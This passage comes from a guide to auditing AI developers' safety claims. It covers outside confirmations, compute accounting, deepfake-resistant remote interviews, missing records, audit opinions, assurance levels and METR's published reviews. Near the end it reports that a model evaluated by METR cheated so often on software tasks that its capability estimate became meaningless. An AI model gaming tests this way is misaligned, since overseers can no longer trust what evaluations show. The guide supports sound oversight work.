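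2.5 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 3,600 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> = 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

The gap is under 4% of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations at which the Illinois audit duty begins, so it is too small to contain a second training run of that size. It could contain a smaller run, or just idle time and crashed jobs. The operator can say when the chips were busy but may have no record of what they were running.

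An outside evaluator can confirm more than the date and score of an evaluation. If the developer and the evaluator both recorded the hash of the evaluator's report or of the model's weights, the auditor can compare the hashes to check that both are referring to the same file. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information about an evaluation rarely shows whether someone softened or withheld negative findings, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. The auditor should therefore ask the evaluator for its original report and for any changes the developer requested. ISA 505 allows auditors to confirm that something does not exist, such as a side agreement that alters a contract. An evaluator could likewise confirm that no other agreement limited what it could report.

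To check whether a developer warned its customers about an incident, the auditor should contact a random sample of customers drawn from billing records, because a list of the warnings sent would omit any customer the developer failed to warn. If the developer failed to warn 10% of a large group, a random sample of 30 has a 1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 96%, chance of including at least one unwarned customer. If only 12 of the 30 reply, and they are typical of the rest, the chance falls to about 72%. The auditor can also contact an outside researcher who reported a fault, ask when the developer acknowledged the report, and then look for it in the developer's incident register.

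### Certificates and the evidence behind them

AI developers often support their security claims with a certificate under an information security standard such as ISO/IEC 27001, or with a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls. The auditor should confirm with the issuer that it issued the document, that the document is still valid, and that it covers the relevant systems. A certificate might cover the sales office's network but not the servers that store model weights. The auditor should also ask the accreditation body or licensing authority whether the issuer is qualified, since a forger can invent a certification company too.

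The issuer's confirmation shows that the certificate is authentic, but not that anyone did the work behind it. In March 2026, for example, an anonymous writer on Substack accused Delve, an American start-up whose software helps companies obtain security certifications, of providing "fake compliance". The writer claimed that Delve gave customers fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place, and that audit firms signed conclusions written in advance.

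Delve rejected the accusations. It said that it did not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors reached the final opinions, and that what the writer called fabricated evidence was a set of templates to help customers document their own processes. An anonymous accusation does not prove that any particular certificate is false, and companies commonly use templates. The two accounts suggest testing whether a company did what its submitted template describes, because the template is false evidence if the company did not.

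An auditor who is shown a certificate obtained through such a service can ask the certifier which records it inspected, whom it interviewed, and which tests it repeated. The auditor can then choose one control from the report, such as a quarterly review of access rights, and ask the developer for the underlying records from one quarter. Identical wording in several companies' reports is a reason to look further, although legitimate reports also share a lot of standard text. If the certifier will not describe its work, the auditor can still state that the developer holds the certificate, but should not use it as evidence that the controls operate.

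### When no suitable outsider can answer

No outsider can confirm what the safety committee decided on 9 March, but some may know about events before or after the meeting that could contradict the developer's account of it. The laboratory knows when it sent its report, and a customer with early access knows when it first used the model. If that customer was using the model on 5 March, the launch came before the approval.

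For future meetings, a developer could arrange for an outside witness by inviting an independent observer or having the secretary send each decision to an outside law firm the same day. The firm could later confirm what the decision said and when it received it, but not that the discussion took place.

Some outsiders are not independent enough of the developer. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing power and own stakes in the company, and Microsoft has a similar role at OpenAI. AS 2310 requires auditors to consider what they know about a respondent's motives and possible bias, and to use other procedures if they cannot find a respondent who would give reliable evidence. An investor's answer is still useful, particularly when it goes against the investor's interest or comes from an automatic billing system that the investor's sales staff cannot edit, but it should not be the only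 support for an important finding. According to Warren and Trahan, Microsoft later reversed its denial about the early use of GPT-4 in India, so an auditor who had asked only once might have recorded the denial.

If a developer owns its data centres, auditors have no cloud operator to ask. The electricity supplier can confirm how much power a site used, which puts an upper limit on how much computing took place there, but it cannot confirm what the computing was for.

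Confidentiality agreements can also prevent a reply. Evaluators and cloud operators usually sign them with their clients, and a private auditor generally cannot compel them to answer. The developer can solve much of this by giving them written permission to answer specific questions, ideally in the audit contract, before anyone knows which answers will be inconvenient. If the developer later withdraws that permission, the auditor can treat the withdrawal as ISA 505 treats any refusal by management.

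Outside parties can limit what they reveal. An operator could say whether monthly use exceeded an agreed figure without giving the total, and an evaluator could send only the hash of its report. When information must stay on site, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it there to only part of the audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An outside evaluator could use the same arrangement. Under ISA 505, restrictions on the use of a reply do not necessarily make it unreliable, but if the reply includes a sentence such as "we accept no responsibility for the accuracy of this information", the auditor should ask how the respondent obtained the answer.

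## Remote and recorded interviews

No outsider attended the safety committee's meeting on 9 March, so its five members know best what happened there. Every document may be genuine even if the committee "reviewed the test results" by glancing at one slide, and the auditor will probably learn about the slide only by asking someone who saw it.

In a remote interview, the auditor has to establish that the person on the screen is the named committee member, that they can speak freely, that the recording is complete and unaltered, and that the transcript matches it. Each of these needs its own checks, because even a complete and unaltered recording can be of a witness whose manager is sitting behind the camera.

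### Whether the person on screen is the named employee

The auditor should choose the interviewees. If the developer chooses, it can leave out people whose accounts may differ. For example, if three members of a team signed a memo and two did not, the developer could offer only the three who signed. The auditor can start from a staff list and check it against sources that the people arranging the interviews don't control, such as an outside payroll company's headcount. The auditor can also compare the staff list with earlier access lists from the document system. Someone who had access but is missing from the staff list may have left, and former employees are often worth interviewing.

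The auditor should also send the invitation and host the call. A manager could pose as an auditor to find out which employees would talk, so the invitation should tell employees how to check that it is genuine, for example by phoning the audit firm's public number.

During the call, the auditor confirms the person's identity through a second channel, for instance by sending a code to a phone number that belonged to the employee before the audit. A code sent to a work account is weaker evidence, because the developer's administrators can open the account. In the Wirecard fraud, strangers on video calls claimed to be bank staff, and the auditors had no second channel to confirm their identities.

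A more formal procedure appears in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency. It is meant for organisations that issue login credentials, but an auditor can follow the same three steps:

1. Resolution: collect enough information, such as a name, date of birth and passport number, to single out one person.
2. Validation: check that the identity document is genuine and that its details agree with a reliable source.
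3. Verification: link the document to the person on the call, for example by comparing the face with the photograph.

NIST's guidelines do not allow staff to verify identity with knowledge questions. Likewise, an auditor should not accept someone as the committee's chair just because they can name the chair's university and first employer, which a stand-in could memorise. For video sessions, the guidelines require checks for a virtual camera, software that feeds prepared or altered video into a call. Staff must also learn to notice signs of altered video, such as long delays and inconsistent skin tone, and must make random requests, such as asking the person to move an object in front of their face.

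NIST warns that these measures cannot stop every attack, and it requires people to appear on site for its highest level of assurance. Passport checks also collect sensitive data, so an auditor should probably reserve them for cases where an important finding depends on the witness. The auditor also has to check the safety committee's own records to confirm that a witness sat on it, because a passport does not show this.

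### The Arup fraud and live face swaps

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer and invited him to a video conference about confidential transactions. The fraudsters had impersonated everyone else in the meeting, according to the police statement in *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) reports that the employee made 15 transfers worth about $25.6 million and discovered the fraud when he checked with head office.

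The deepfake was fairly simple. According to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator, the police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public clips, and the employee never interacted with them during the meeting. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message. Because the video was prerecorded, an unexpected question would probably have exposed them.

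In a live face swap, software puts another person's face on someone who can hear and answer, so asking questions is not enough to detect it. Arup's chief information officer used open-source software to make a live deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes, though he did not find it very convincing, according to the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025).

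Asking the caller to move can reveal faults in a face swap. For *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 with live face swaps, using six volunteers and two face-swap programs. A system gave the volunteers random instructions, such as to turn their head, smile or cover part of their face. A detector's AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.878 while the volunteers sat still and averaged 0.988 across the movements.

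The complete system wrongly rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). At that rate, an auditor who interviewed 20 real employees would expect about two false alarms. A failed test should therefore lead to another identity check rather than an accusation.

Some movements helped detection more than others. Against FaceFusion, one of the programs, covering part of the face lowered the AUC to 0.840, from 0.910 when sitting still. Firc and colleagues had switched on a feature that preserves objects in front of the face, which may explain the result. The random requests that NIST suggests may therefore work poorly against some tools if they involve only objects in front of the face. Turning the head gave better scores, but six volunteers are too few to rank the movements reliably. The study also measured detection by software, so it does not show how often an auditor watching the same movements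 would notice a fake.

### How well people and software recognise fakes

Most people are poor at recognising synthetic faces and voices in short clips. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested listeners on recordings of 220 speakers and AI copies of their voices. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested the same 172 people on both still faces and voices. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, showed people silent videos of one person speaking, some real and some made by recent video generators.

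| Study | What people judged | Fakes recognised | Genuine items recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Voices, in clips of about 5 seconds on average | 60.8% | 67.4% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Still faces, shown for 2.75 seconds | 57.3% | 73.6% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Voices, in clips of similar length | 51.4% | 56.5% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Silent 5-second videos | 52.6% | 76.0% |

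The two rows for Ivory and colleagues are calculated from the shares of answers they published. Their participants tended to answer "real" even though they knew that some items were fake, so an auditor who isn't expecting a fake may do worse. For voices, participants' confidence did not predict their accuracy.

Comparing a caller's voice with a recording of an old conference talk is also a weak check. In a separate experiment by Barrington and colleagues, listeners judged that a real voice and its AI copy belonged to the same person about 80% of the time. A former colleague may be a better judge, because *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that people who know a voice well may be harder to fool.

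An interview gives the auditor more material to judge than a five-second clip. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), 80.5% of people who had talked live to an AI agent said afterwards that they had realised this within 10 seconds, and 1.0% said they never did. But these figures are self-reported, and an agent that composes its own replies is probably easier to detect than a human impostor using a face swap.

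Deepfake detection software is not reliable enough to decide whether an interview is genuine. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors, all trained on an older dataset. Their AUCs ranged from 0.756 to 0.943 on an earlier collection of deepfakes, but from 0.440 to 0.697 on the new videos, in some cases no better than guessing. Better tuning can help. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, raised one simple method to 81% accuracy on deepfakes from the internet, close to the 82% of the best commercial tool, but both are still wrong almost one time in five. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, found that ordinary image compression can significantly weaken detectors, and video calls are heavily compressed.

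Managers at an AI developer who want false testimony can ask a real employee to give it, so impersonation is probably not the main danger in an audit. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) distinguishes identifying synthetic media from preventing deception, and deepfake tests would not detect false testimony from a coached employee.

### Whether the interviewee can speak freely

Managers and company lawyers should not attend employee interviews. A company lawyer represents the company, whose interests may conflict with the employee's. If the developer insists on sending a lawyer, the auditor should record the lawyer's name and any interventions, and disclose in the audit report that the lawyer attended. An employee's own lawyer is less of a concern, as long as the developer did not choose them.

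At the start of the interview, the auditor asks the interviewee to pan the camera around the room and close the door, and repeats the request later without warning. This will reveal a manager across the table, but not an earpiece or messages on a second screen. The developer may also monitor its own laptops. Using a personal device at home avoids this, but the employee may not be allowed to discuss confidential work on it, so the auditor should agree on a suitable device with the developer beforehand.

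The interview should begin with an open request, such as "Tell me what happened at the meeting on 9 March." The auditor then asks for details that are not in the memo:

- What was on the screen when the committee discussed the tests?
- Who raised a concern, and what did the others reply?
- How long did the discussion last?
- What have you read, and whom have you spoken to, in preparation for this interview?

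If the auditor interviews the committee members one after another on the same day, they have little time to compare notes. Suppose the chair says that everyone read the 60-page test report, while another member remembers only a slide with a green tick. The auditor should ask each of them for the files they opened and check the document system's access records. A disagreement about who spoke first matters much less, since honest people forget such things.

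Several interviewees may use identical phrases because they were coached or because they have just reread the same memo. The auditor can interview people managers might not think to brief, such as the assistant who booked a meeting or the engineer who made a slide.

After the interview, each interviewee should have a private way to reach the auditor outside the developer's systems. Someone who gave a cautious answer may want to correct it later. If the correction amounts to whistleblowing, the employee may also need legal protection.

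Meeting in person gives the auditor more control over the room, but interviewees may still have been briefed beforehand. The case for meeting in person rests largely on experience, and Kreston describes the value that auditors place on informal conversations at a client's premises as anecdotal. The deepfake experiments do not compare remote and in-person interviews, so they cannot show which produces more truthful answers. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2024), a guide to remote auditing, does not treat remote methods as a replacement for on-site ones. A reasonable compromise is to hold most interviews remotely and visit the few people whose accounts could change a major finding.

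### Whether to record at all

A recording protects both sides against misquotation, but it also preserves the face and voice of an employee who may fear losing their job. If interviewees know that managers could hear the recording, they may say only what is safe.

The auditor should let interviewees choose between video, audio only, and notes taken by two auditors. Notes are weaker evidence of an interviewee's exact words, but a frank answer in notes may be more useful than a guarded one on video. The auditor can also use an unrecorded conversation to learn which documents to request, then base the finding on those documents without quoting the employee.

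Removing names does not always conceal an interviewee's identity. If a committee has only five members, everyone in the company may know who "a member who opposed the launch" is. Interviewing all five at least prevents managers from using the auditor's calendar to work out who disclosed something.

The audit contract should bar the developer from obtaining interview recordings or raw notes and from punishing anyone for taking part. The auditor needs to follow local law. Some places, including California, require everyone on a confidential call to consent to recording. Auditors should not promise absolute secrecy, since a court may order them to hand over their files.

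### Keeping the recording complete and unaltered

The auditor should make the recording from the auditor's own account and store it outside the developer's systems. A workable procedure is:

1. At the start, state the date, the time and the names of everyone present.
2. Record all participants, not only the person speaking, so that a reviewer can see reactions and interruptions.
3. Before any pause, state the time and the reason, and do so again when the recording resumes.
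4. At the end, download the original file, compute its hash, and send the hash to the interviewee.
5. Keep the original unedited and work from a copy.

The hash also protects the interviewee, who can use it to show if the auditor later changes the file, without keeping a copy that a manager might demand to see. It cannot show that the recording was complete when the auditor computed the hash, so the pauses need an explanation on the recording itself.

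Provenance standards attach this kind of protection to the media file. The best known comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera or program that supports the standard adds a digitally signed manifest, which contains a hash of the content and statements about how it was made or edited. Editing software that supports the standard adds a new manifest that refers to the earlier one, so a viewer can follow the file's history.

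A valid manifest shows which key signed that history and that the content still matches it, but not that the scene was real or the speaker honest. If someone points such a camera at a screen showing a face swap, the camera will sign the result. If the developer controls the signing software, its administrators could also sign a false history. A missing manifest proves little, because anyone can remove one and many programs drop it when they convert a file.

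If the auditor records the interview, a hash with an outside time stamp protects the recording about as well as C2PA would. C2PA would be more useful for recordings that a developer makes itself in future, because its record of the file's history could begin when the recording is filmed.

### Checking the transcript

Automatic transcription can reverse the meaning of an answer by dropping one word, so that "we did not approve the public launch" becomes "we did approve the public launch". Transcription programs also attribute words to the wrong speaker, get version numbers wrong and sometimes insert words that nobody spoke. Someone on the audit team should listen to the whole recording of an important interview while reading the transcript, and check every quotation in the audit report against the audio.

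The auditor should not send confidential interviews to a transcription service that the audited developer runs. This is a real possibility when the developer sells AI models, and the auditor can avoid it by transcribing the interviews with a program that runs on their own computer.

The interviewee should then confirm the transcript through the private channel. Corrections should go in a separate, dated note so the original words remain visible. If an employee withdraws an important statement, the auditor should ask privately what changed and whether anyone else has read the transcript.

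The developer doesn't need the interview transcripts to respond to the audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors while preventing them from unduly influencing the conclusions. The auditor can provide such an opportunity by showing the developer draft findings that do not reveal who said what.

### Recordings the developer made earlier

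The developer in the invented case also sent a video in which the committee's chair describes the meeting to a member of the compliance staff. The auditor did not choose the interviewee, ask the questions, see the room or control the recording. Hashing the video on arrival allows the auditor to detect only changes made after that point.

The auditor should ask for the original file, the date and purpose of the recording, the names of everyone in the room, and a list of any other interviews from the same period. If the compliance staff interviewed all five members but the developer sent only one video, the other four interviews may contain a different account. The auditor can also look for signs of cuts, such as a sudden change in background noise or a clock that jumps ahead, though an innocent interruption can produce the same signs.

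The best test is to interview the chair again, without showing them the video first, and ask about details the video leaves out. If the chair has left the company or refuses, the auditor should treat the video as a statement supplied by the developer. Once the auditor has established its date and origin, the video is evidence of what the chair said that day, but it is not enough to show that the committee approved the launch.

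An early recording can still be valuable. If the compliance staff made it on 10 March, the chair's memory was fresh and perhaps nobody was preparing for an audit yet. If a later interview contradicts that account, the auditor has a specific question to ask the other four members.

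## What the auditor does when records are missing or cannot be authenticated

A developer can mislead an auditor using only genuine records, by withholding the ones that would change the conclusion. In the invented case, the developer could leave out the minutes of the 11 March meeting at which the committee withdrew its approval. Examining the memo more closely won't reveal the omission, so the auditor has to work out which records ought to exist and ask for them.

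### Looking for records that nobody supplied

Gaps in numbering are the easiest sign of missing records to check. If the developer supplies minutes 14, 15 and 17, the auditor asks for 16. But an omission at the end of a series leaves no gap. If the auditor asks for all minutes up to the launch and receives 14 to 17, there could still be an 18 from a later meeting before the launch. The auditor should therefore also request the first minutes after the launch, because if those are numbered 19, one set is missing.

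Managers can renumber a series, so the auditor also needs lists that people made for other purposes.

| List made for another purpose | Files to match against it | Innocent reason for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar entries for the safety committee | Minutes | Somebody cancelled the meeting |
| Model versions on customers' invoices | Launch approvals and evaluation logs | One version has two names |
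| Monthly compute bills | Training runs and test jobs | Chips stood idle or jobs crashed |
| Customer complaints | Incident reports | The event was too minor to report |

An auditor can use two incomplete lists to estimate how many items are missing from both. Suppose the calendar shows 24 committee meetings in a year, the developer supplies minutes for 20, and 16 meetings appear in both. The calendar then contains 80% of the meetings with minutes. If it also contains 80% of all meetings, there were about 24 / 0.8 = 30. The two lists together cover 24 + 20 − 16 = 28, so about two meetings are in neither. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations. The method assumes that being missing from one list doesn't make a meeting more likely to be missing from the other, which would be false if managers hid meetings by removing them from both.

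Matching also requires the same names in both lists. In a review of Anthropic in autumn 2026, METR received information about unreleased models under codenames such as "Model 3", which differ from the company's internal ones, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Such codenames are a reasonable way to protect secrets, but an auditor cannot look up "Model 3" in a compute bill. The developer could draw up a table of both sets of names at the start, give the auditor its hash, and let one member of the audit team read it on site.

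#### Compute accounting

Compute accounting means tracking how a developer uses its computing power, to verify that the developer used it as described and to look for large undisclosed training runs. The auditor compares the operator's bill with the developer's job records, then subtracts idle time and failed jobs to find how much computing power remains unexplained.

The auditor should add up the unexplained amounts over a long period. The one-month gap in the earlier example was under 4% of the Illinois threshold, but the same gap every month for a year would total 43%.

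Matching totals don't show that the developer described each job honestly, so the auditor can pick some of the largest jobs and ask for their code, their output files and the names of the people who started them. Brundage and colleagues consider compute accounting technically difficult and expect auditors at lower assurance levels to take claims about compute on trust.

#### Public and private documents

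Brundage and colleagues also recommend structured comparisons of a company's public and private documents. The auditor can list each safety claim in the public text, find the matching passage in the internal version, and mark every failed test or qualification that the public text omits.

Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report and other non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

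#### Protected whistleblowing

An employee may know about a record that isn't on any list. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and, at the highest assurance levels, rewards for whistleblowing. Like the private channel for interviewees, these channels should go directly to the auditor and bypass the developer's systems.

A whistleblower's tip can be as short as "ask for the minutes of 11 March". If only five people knew about that meeting, requesting exactly those minutes would expose the source. Asking for all the minutes from February to April is safer. The auditor should also treat a tip as a lead rather than as evidence, especially if the whistleblower could earn a reward.

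The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades eight leading AI developers, includes 16 questions on whistleblowing policies in its company survey. The answers describe a company's policy but don't show whether employees trust it. If nobody has used a reporting channel, there may have been nothing to report, or people may have been afraid to use it.

### What a random sample can show

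Suppose a developer supplies 400 records, 8 of them false, and the auditor draws 30 at random. The sample misses all the false records only if each of them is among the 370 that the auditor did not draw. The chance of drawing at least one is therefore

1 − (370/400 × 369/399 × … × 363/393) ≈ 0.47

This is the chance of drawing a false record, which the auditor must then recognise. If the auditor recognises half of the false records drawn, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 26%. To have a 95% chance of even drawing one, the auditor would need to sample 124 records, nearly a third of the total.

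If the auditor finds one false record among the 30, they should find out how it became false and draw a larger sample, not just correct it. At that rate, 400 records would include about 13 false ones.

To check whether the records are complete, the auditor can pick 30 meetings at random from the calendar and ask for the minutes of each, because a sample of the developer's own files cannot reveal a withheld record. If 8 of 400 meetings lack minutes, the chance of picking at least one of them is 47%. Missing minutes are also much easier to recognise than false ones.

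### From a doubt to a decision

When a check raises a doubt about an important record, the auditor can proceed in this order:

1. Ask for the native file and its version history. A request for several files at once avoids revealing which one is in doubt. The auditor should also ask the developer in writing to suspend any automatic deletion of logs.
2. Look for corroboration from people and systems that the author of the record does not control, preferably outside the company.
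3. Bring in a forensic expert if the answer depends on skills the team lacks.
4. Go on site to examine the paper original or use the system directly.
5. Inform the company's board and, where the law or the contract requires or allows it, the regulator.
6. Qualify the conclusion or withhold it.

Most doubts will be resolved at the first or second step by a simple explanation, such as a cancelled meeting or a badly named file. If the evidence points to senior managers, the auditor should go to the board earlier, before those managers have time to prepare for a visit. The audit contract should name a non-executive board member for the auditor to contact. It should also state when the auditor may contact a regulator, because a confidentiality clause could otherwise prevent the auditor from doing so.

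An auditor who hires an expert is still responsible for the conclusion. The rules are in ISA 620, which IDI's *Monitoring Tool for Review of Financial Audit Engagement* restates in a checklist for public-sector auditors. The auditor must evaluate the expert's competence and objectivity, including any relationship that could bias the expert. If the expert relies on data that matter to the result, the auditor must also evaluate whether those data are relevant, complete and accurate. Even excellent work by a document examiner may therefore leave a record's authenticity in doubt if the examiner receives only the developer's scan.

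### Scope limitations and the audit opinion

A scope limitation is a restriction that keeps the auditor from getting evidence the audit needs. A developer might refuse access to a committee's minutes, or an engineer might have deleted the logs long before the audit. Under ISA 705, the effect of such a gap on an auditor's opinion on a company's accounts depends on whether the problem is material, meaning large enough to influence readers' decisions, and whether it is pervasive, broadly meaning not confined to particular parts of the accounts.

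| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has enough evidence, and it shows a misstatement | Qualified opinion: the accounts are sound except for a stated matter | Adverse opinion: the accounts are wrong as a whole |
| The auditor cannot get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion |

The same distinctions apply to safety claims. If an auditor checks ten launches and the approval records for one are missing, a qualified conclusion that excludes that launch is still useful. If the developer cannot authenticate any of its approvals, the auditor should decline to give a conclusion about the approval process.

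When management imposes a limitation after the audit has begun, and it is likely to lead to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, the auditor must ask management to remove it. If management refuses, the auditor normally informs the board and looks for another way to get the evidence. If that fails and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor withdraws where that is practicable and legal, and otherwise disclaims an opinion.

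For AI audits, a published disclaimer will often be better than withdrawal, since the public may never learn why an auditor left.

IDI also restates two rules from ISA 210 that apply to the contract. The auditor must not accept an audit if management proposes a limit on its scope that the auditor believes would lead to a disclaimer of opinion, unless the law requires the audit. The auditor also must not agree to lower the level of assurance midway without a reasonable justification. For example, a developer that learns of a suspicious log should not be able to turn its audit into an informal review.

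Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. ISA 705, which they cite as a precedent, supports only part of this. Under that standard, auditors who cannot obtain evidence issue a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, and they need evidence of a misstatement to issue an adverse opinion. An unexplained refusal is a good reason to doubt management's other statements, but it does not prove that the committee withdrew its approval.

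### Why management's word cannot replace missing evidence

A developer that cannot produce a record may instead offer a written representation, which is a signed letter stating, for example, that a meeting took place and that nobody has withheld anything. Under the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), auditors must request one in every audit of accounts, but it does not provide enough evidence on its own about anything it covers, according to XRB's *ISA (NZ) 580 Written Representations* (2011), the New Zealand edition of ISA 580.

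Managers who deliberately withheld the minutes of 11 March would probably also sign a letter denying it, and honest managers may not know that the minutes exist. The IAASB began revising ISA 580 in 2004 partly out of concern that auditors were relying too heavily on such letters.

A written representation from management is still useful, particularly for completeness. Other evidence can never fully establish that management has handed over everything relevant, so the auditor has to ask. XRB notes that a written request may also make managers consider the question more carefully, and that if they refuse or change the wording, this may alert the auditor to a problem.

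A manager is more likely to check the records before signing a specific statement, such as "we have provided the minutes of every safety committee meeting from 1 January to 31 March, including any that postponed or reversed an approval", than a general one, such as "we have provided all relevant information".

ISA 580 requires the auditor to disclaim an opinion if management refuses to confirm that it has provided all the agreed information, or if the auditor has serious doubts about management's integrity. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* includes the explanation that the possible effects on the accounts are pervasive because they are not confined to particular items.

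### The four AI Assurance Levels

A financial auditor's opinion comes with an established level of assurance, but a reader of an AI audit may not know how hard the auditor looked for deception. Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to give readers this information.

| Level | What it takes on trust | Deception or error it could detect | Typical access | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
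|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | The company's statements, largely at face value | Glaring gaps between policies and documents, but no intentional concealment | A few weeks to a few months; several model versions through an online interface; some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Negligence, departures from policy, cherry-picked test results | Months; samples of logs, compute records, decision records, interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
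| AAL-3, high | That monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large secret training runs if compute accounting is adequate | Several years; full access to models, authority to examine any decision, continuous access to relevant internal messages | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | That nobody has an entirely new evasion method or an unknown way to break the cryptography | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

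Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain. The two later dates also depend on large investments starting soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of the most capable systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay.

In the invented case, an AAL-1 auditor would probably accept the memo. An AAL-2 auditor would read the release checklist, repeat some of the tests and interview staff, and might learn about the 11 March meeting if an interviewee mentioned it. An AAL-3 auditor would have followed the decision as the committee made it. An AAL-4 auditor would also consider whether managers had tampered with the monitoring.

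The scheme's main strength is that it makes the assumptions of each kind of audit explicit. A finding of no evidence of deception is much weaker if the auditor assumed there was no deception.

Each level combines access, duration, methods and independence, which is one weakness of the scale. A team could have AAL-2 access to documents but accept most of them untested, and a single number would hide this. The boundary between AAL-1 and AAL-2 is also less clear than it appears in the table. The table lists cherry-picking test results as detectable at AAL-2, but a company that deliberately shows an auditor only its best results is already deceiving the auditor.

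The larger problem is that AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, assumes that managers are not being deceptive, and deception by managers is the threat that internal records are worst at revealing. Several people who wrote the proposal also work for organisations that test or assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They know the work well, but their employers could benefit from greater demand for it.

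*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the AI developers' association Frontier Model Forum, classifies outside assessments by their purpose rather than by how much confidence they justify. An assessor may confirm the developer's results, test its claims with other methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. To confirm results, an assessor can repeat tests, review the test design, or check whether the developer's reasoning supports its safety conclusion.

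Only the first of these methods directly tests the reported results. A developer can reason logically from a false log, so an assessor who reviews only the reasoning should say that they did not review the evidence.

### What published reviews tell readers about their evidence

METR's recent reviews show how much a report can disclose about its sources. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels each of METR's model evaluations "Partnership" or "No company involvement". METR accepts no payment for this work, though developers have given it access and free use of their models.

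In August 2025, METR used an "assurance checklist" in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers, which were essentially written representations, made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. Lucas Sato of METR later said that the published report left out some of the checklist's details and wording, but that no redaction affected the conclusions. Without the exact wording, outsiders cannot judge how much OpenAI committed itself to.

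In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task, in human working time, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR reported that it considered neither figure robust. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of others, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

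OpenAI also had to approve that report before publication. METR said it had not changed any conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

Other METR reports begin with a statement about redactions. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives the exact dates of the assessment and states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

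METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The report includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help others speed up their own development.

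Readers can learn from a redaction statement whether the company removed something from the report, but not whether it gave the reviewers everything or how the reviewers checked what they received. That matters here because METR worked from internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks and from interviews with employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Some of the evidence was also subjective, and subjective answers can be poor measurements even when they are authentic. For example, The Indian Express reports that employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive.

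### A model statement for an audit report

An audit report should disclose the limits of its evidence next to the finding they affect. For the invented case, the statement could read:

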